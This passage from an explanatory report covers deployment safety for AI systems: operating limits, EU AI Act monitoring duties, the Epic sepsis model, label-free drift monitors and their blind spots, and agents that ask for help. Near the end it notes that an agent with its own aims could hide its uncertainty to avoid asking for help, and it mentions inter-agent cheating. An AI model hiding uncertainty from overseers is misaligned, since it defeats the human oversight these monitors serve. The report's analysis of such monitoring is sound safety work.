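where τ is the highest risk the developer considers acceptable. For the pedestrian detector, one such claim is that it gets at most 9.2% of images wrong as long as night images make up no more than 40% of the total and nothing else changes. Tests before release can support the statement as a whole. They can't make the "if" part true, because that depends on what customers do afterwards.

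Someone therefore has to keep the system's use inside the conditions, notice when it leaves them, and respond. A rough calculation shows how much depends on noticing. Suppose a model's error rate is at most 1% inside S, and its use falls outside S in 10% of weeks. In four-fifths of those weeks the operator notices and hands the work to people, who get 2% of cases wrong. In the rest, the model might be wrong about everything. If every week brings the same amount of work, the overall error rate is at most

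0.9 × 1% + 0.08 × 2% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 3.1%

About two-thirds of the total comes from the few weeks when nobody noticed a departure from S. Halving the model's error rate inside S would lower the total by less than half a point, while noticing half of the missed departures would lower it by about one point.

### Limits on use

Engineers who build automated vehicles call the stated conditions the operational design domain. These include the types of road, speeds, weather and times of day in which a driving system is meant to work. The first United Nations rules for automated lane keeping allowed it only at speeds up to 60 km/h (later amendments raised this limit), on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the car is about to leave those conditions, it signals the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't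 respond, it slows to a stop.

A car can check most of these conditions itself, using a map, a speedometer and a rain sensor. But the list may leave out something that matters. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, cites the official investigation of a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car hit a pedestrian. One cause was that the car couldn't identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Limits on speed and weather would not have excluded that situation, though restricting the car to roads without pedestrians would have.

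The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the risks of both throughout the system's life, and to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The thresholds correspond to τ, and the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse together correspond roughly to S.

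The Act treats the two parts of S differently, however. Testing must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. For foreseeable misuse, Recital 65 encourages providers to consider additional training but doesn't require it, so a provider may be able to rely on warnings or design limits instead. Under Article 10, training and test data must take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, to the extent that the intended purpose requires. A provider that sells a tumour classifier to hospitals in Portugal would struggle to defend a test set drawn only from the Netherlands.

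The provider writes the intended purpose, which gives it a reason to write a narrow one. The definition limits this by counting sales material as well as the instructions, so a provider can't advertise a system for every hospital and then restrict it to five in the manual. Article 3 of the Act seems clear that the provider's intention determines the purpose, though White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), a law firm's guide, complains that the definition of foreseeable misuse doesn't explain whose intention counts. The guide's objection that "sufficiently representative" data has no useful definition is stronger, since two careful engineers could disagree about whether 100 scans from a new region are enough.

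General-purpose products are the hardest case because one employee can quickly put them to a use outside their limits. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs. That would change the intended purpose for that company, which could then become the legal provider of a high-risk system without realising it. The rule gives employers a reason to police such use, but it doesn't ensure that Microsoft learns of it.

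These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only the quality management standard for high-risk systems had come out, so providers still have little official help in deciding what counts as enough evidence.

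### Checking performance where the model is used

Epic, which makes software for hospital records, built a model to warn staff about patients likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. The model had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and 50% for guessing. At the threshold the study used, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

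Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the hospital had been relying on a figure measured elsewhere without knowing how well it applied locally. A monitor that compared each month with the one before might have found nothing wrong, because the model may never have worked well at Michigan. Monitoring has to start with a local test that establishes baseline performance. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

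Regulators now expect some monitoring of this kind. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The purpose, according to Recital 155, is to let providers correct problems in time. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, so providers of stand-alone systems may have as little as three months to use them before the rules apply.

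The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for a stated intended use. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and how to detect and respond to drift, a gradual change in inputs or performance. The FDA set no new requirements in this request, but it treated a test before release as insufficient evidence of how a device will perform later, because patients, clinical practice and equipment change.

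### Detecting failures without correct answers

Measuring performance requires correct answers, which are often late or expensive. Inputs are available immediately, so the easiest check is whether they have changed. But many changes don't reduce performance, as with the product reviews and driving photographs that Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS. An operator who investigates every change in the inputs will mostly find that the model still works.

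Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor that tries to flag only harmful changes. Models that fit the training data about equally well should mostly agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on unfamiliar ones, as the labelling rules g and g′ do. The monitor therefore measures disagreement, in three steps:

1. Train the model with a final layer that produces a probability distribution over scores for each possible answer, instead of a single set of scores. The average prediction is the one people use. Random draws from the distribution give alternative predictions.
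2. Take m inputs from held-out training-distribution data and draw K alternative sets of answers to them. For each set, calculate the share of answers that differ from the model's own, and record the largest share, φ. Repeat this with many samples of m inputs to see how φ varies when nothing has changed.
3. After release, collect m new inputs and calculate φ in the same way. Raise an alarm if φ falls within the top share α of the recorded values.

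The third step controls false alarms. If α is 10% and the inputs haven't changed, about one batch in ten triggers an alarm. The monitor doesn't need the training data after release, which helps a hospital that can't keep old patient records. However, the developer has to build the monitor into the model from the start.

The table gives the share of harmful shifts that three methods detected from 50 unlabelled inputs, with α set to 10%. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, needs the training data and further training after release. The input comparison trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

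| Shift | New monitor | Detectron | Input comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records, other hospitals | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, new collection | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tumour images, other hospitals | 99% | 96% | 59% |

The second row supports the case for measuring disagreement. The new pictures look so much like the old ones that comparing inputs found nothing, although models are less accurate on them. In the heart-disease row, however, comparing inputs worked best, and the new monitor's detection rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 33 points. With batches of 20, it caught only 25% of harmful shifts. Larger batches generally make the monitor more reliable but take longer to collect.

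Nguyen and colleagues also tried the monitor on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and tracked it in half-year steps. Its performance hardly fell, and the monitor raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures that included other ages. Performance fell clearly as the share of other ages grew, and every method they compared detected the shift. The first test is more useful because a hospital will mostly see years of ordinary change that does little harm. But the outcomes in this task are known within two weeks, so a hospital could wait and count the errors. The monitor's advantage is that it can warn the hospital earlier.

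### Failures the monitor can't see

The theory behind the monitor assumes that the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Concept shift breaks that assumption. If doctors adopt a new treatment and patients with the same records start to survive, the predictions can become wrong even though the inputs and the disagreement do not change.

Even without concept shift, an alarm doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. Let ε be the model's error rate in training and κ an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. By the definition of that distance, the probability that two classifiers disagree can't rise by more than κ. Nguyen and colleagues argue that accuracy must have fallen if the disagreement between the model and some equally good classifier rises by at least 2(κ + ε), but no real shift satisfies that condition. A fall in accuracy does imply a rise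 in disagreement if the true labelling rule is among the classifiers under consideration, because that rule is itself a good classifier and disagrees with the model more than before.

That still doesn't guarantee an alarm, because the monitor tracks only the largest disagreement. Suppose one good classifier already disagrees with the model a lot on the training distribution, and a different one begins to disagree after release. The largest disagreement may not rise, and the paper proves that when it doesn't, the detection rate is only on the order of the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the monitor receives. This is less likely with an accurate model, because classifiers that are all nearly right can disagree on fewer inputs.

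In practice, the alternative answers are drawn from the model's own probabilities, so the monitor can miss anything the model doesn't use. For example, suppose the earlier model, which relies only on chest tubes, has probabilities that match its training data. It gives a 100% probability of a collapsed lung to patients with a tube and 9% to patients without one. On the training data, randomly drawn answers differ from the model's own for 5% of images, which is also its error rate. Neither untreated patients nor healthy volunteers have tubes, so disagreement rises to 9% in both groups. But the error rate rises to 50% among untreated patients, if half of them have a collapsed lung, and falls to zero among the volunteers. Distinguishing the two groups requires correct answers for some of the images.

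### Retraining and withdrawal

After an alarm, an operator can retrain the model, but this requires correct answers for data from the new distribution, and the model's influence can make the recorded answers wrong. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat a patient in time, the record may show no sepsis, and retraining on that record would treat the alert as a mistake. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases like this, which arise when a system's outputs affect its later inputs.

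Retraining also produces a different model, and the evidence for the old one's safety may not apply to it. Under the AI Act, a change counts as a "substantial modification" if the first assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance, or if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The FDA's December 2024 guidance similarly lets a manufacturer describe in advance both future changes and how it will test them, then make those changes without applying again each time. This makes regular retraining practical, but only for shifts that the manufacturer expected.

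Sometimes the best response is to stop using the model. Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, when the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was raising too many false alerts. Under the AI Act, a provider recalls a system by taking it back from customers or disabling it, and withdraws a system by stopping further supply. A provider can do either only if it knows who has the system and can reach them, which may not be possible if anyone can download the model.

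### Asking for help

Retraining takes time, and some mistakes have to be prevented before it could finish. Plaut's agenda concerns what an AI system should do when it meets something unfamiliar. The main example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface that held only mugs and ingredients. After release, the robot finds a vase in the way. Breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are consistent with all three. Adding vases to the training data would solve this case, but nobody can add every object. Constant human supervision would be too slow and expensive, and an AI supervisor could have the same problem as the robot. Plaut therefore wants the robot to recognise that it is uncertain, ask a person, and do nothing risky until the person answers.

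One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and carried on to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert and compared rules for when it should do so. Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent asked for help when its probability for its most likely action was low. Under the other, it asked at random at each step, so a request became more likely the longer a level took. More elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than choosing levels at random, perhaps because they are suited to larger changes than a small coin in a new place. Plaut points out that asking after a delay works here only because walking to the wrong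 place does no harm. If the wall had killed the player, help would often have come too late.

In a second experiment, language-model agents were told that they could quit a risky task. The experiment covered 12 models and 144 tasks involving tools, and another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. The experiment did not test a general reminder to be careful, which Plaut notes might have worked just as well. The tasks came from a benchmark for finding risky behaviour, so the loss of helpfulness could differ in ordinary work.

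For chatbots, abstaining requires a usable measure of confidence. Across 15 language models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, Plaut and colleagues found that the probabilities of models fine-tuned for chat were badly calibrated, so a probability of 90% did not mean a 90% chance of being right. But answers with higher probabilities were still correct more often. An operator can therefore test the model on real questions with known answers and choose a threshold below which it abstains. The threshold may need resetting after a shift, which again requires known answers.

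A theoretical result shows that an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help can come close to the mentor's performance even when some mistakes are permanent, while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero over time. The algorithm must be able to measure exactly how much a new situation differs from earlier ones, which Plaut calls unrealistic. What it learned in one situation must also remain roughly valid in similar ones, and this is another assumption about which shifts can happen.

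Plaut presents the agenda as a partial solution. It doesn't cover failures that were already present in training but too rare to notice, or harm that arises between agents that are each safe alone. Vaid found something close to the second problem with cheating. The agenda is also meant for training cooperative systems, and an agent with its own aims could hide its uncertainty and never ask for help.

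### The cost of false alarms

Harmful shifts are rare, so most alarms may be false, as with the Gemini probes. Suppose a harmful shift occurs in one week in 100, and a weekly check detects 90% of these shifts and gives a false alarm in 5% of other weeks. In 100 weeks, the check will raise about 0.9 true alarms and 5 false ones, so an alarm has about a 15% chance of being real. If the operator can only shut the model down or carry on, shutting it down after an alarm is worthwhile when the harm this would prevent, if the alarm is real, is at least 6.5 times the loss from doing without the model.

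After an alarm, the operator could first get correct answers for 100 recent cases and shut the model down only if its accuracy has fallen. If this check detects 95% of real problems and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises to about 78%. The model stays in use while someone finds the answers, so this approach suits a system whose mistakes are tolerable for a few days. If a system could do irreversible harm, the operator has to shut it down before running the check.

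People also respond less to alarms that are usually wrong. Nguyen and colleagues mention this "alert fatigue" as a reason to use larger batches. At Michigan, staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and a nurse who has checked seven patients without sepsis may be slower to check the eighth.

Requests for help add up too. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 200 steps a day and ask for help unnecessarily on 1% of them. At five minutes each, answering those 2,000 daily requests would take about 21 full-time staff, who might start approving requests without reading them. Plaut accepts that asking for help may become unworkable when there are too many agents for each supervisor, and argues that in high-stakes fields nobody should deploy agents that people can't at least partly supervise. The theoretical result is that requests become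 less frequent in the long run, but it doesn't include an estimate for the first year.

Stopping can also do harm. In Plaut's mathematical model of an agent without a mentor, abstaining always has a value of zero. But a car that stops in the fast lane or a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may do worse than zero, and a hospital that turns off its sepsis alerts loses the cases they would have caught. The operator therefore has to test the fallback under the same shifts that would trigger it. For example, if an automated car hands control back to its driver in heavy snow, the operator has to test whether drivers can take over safely in those conditions.
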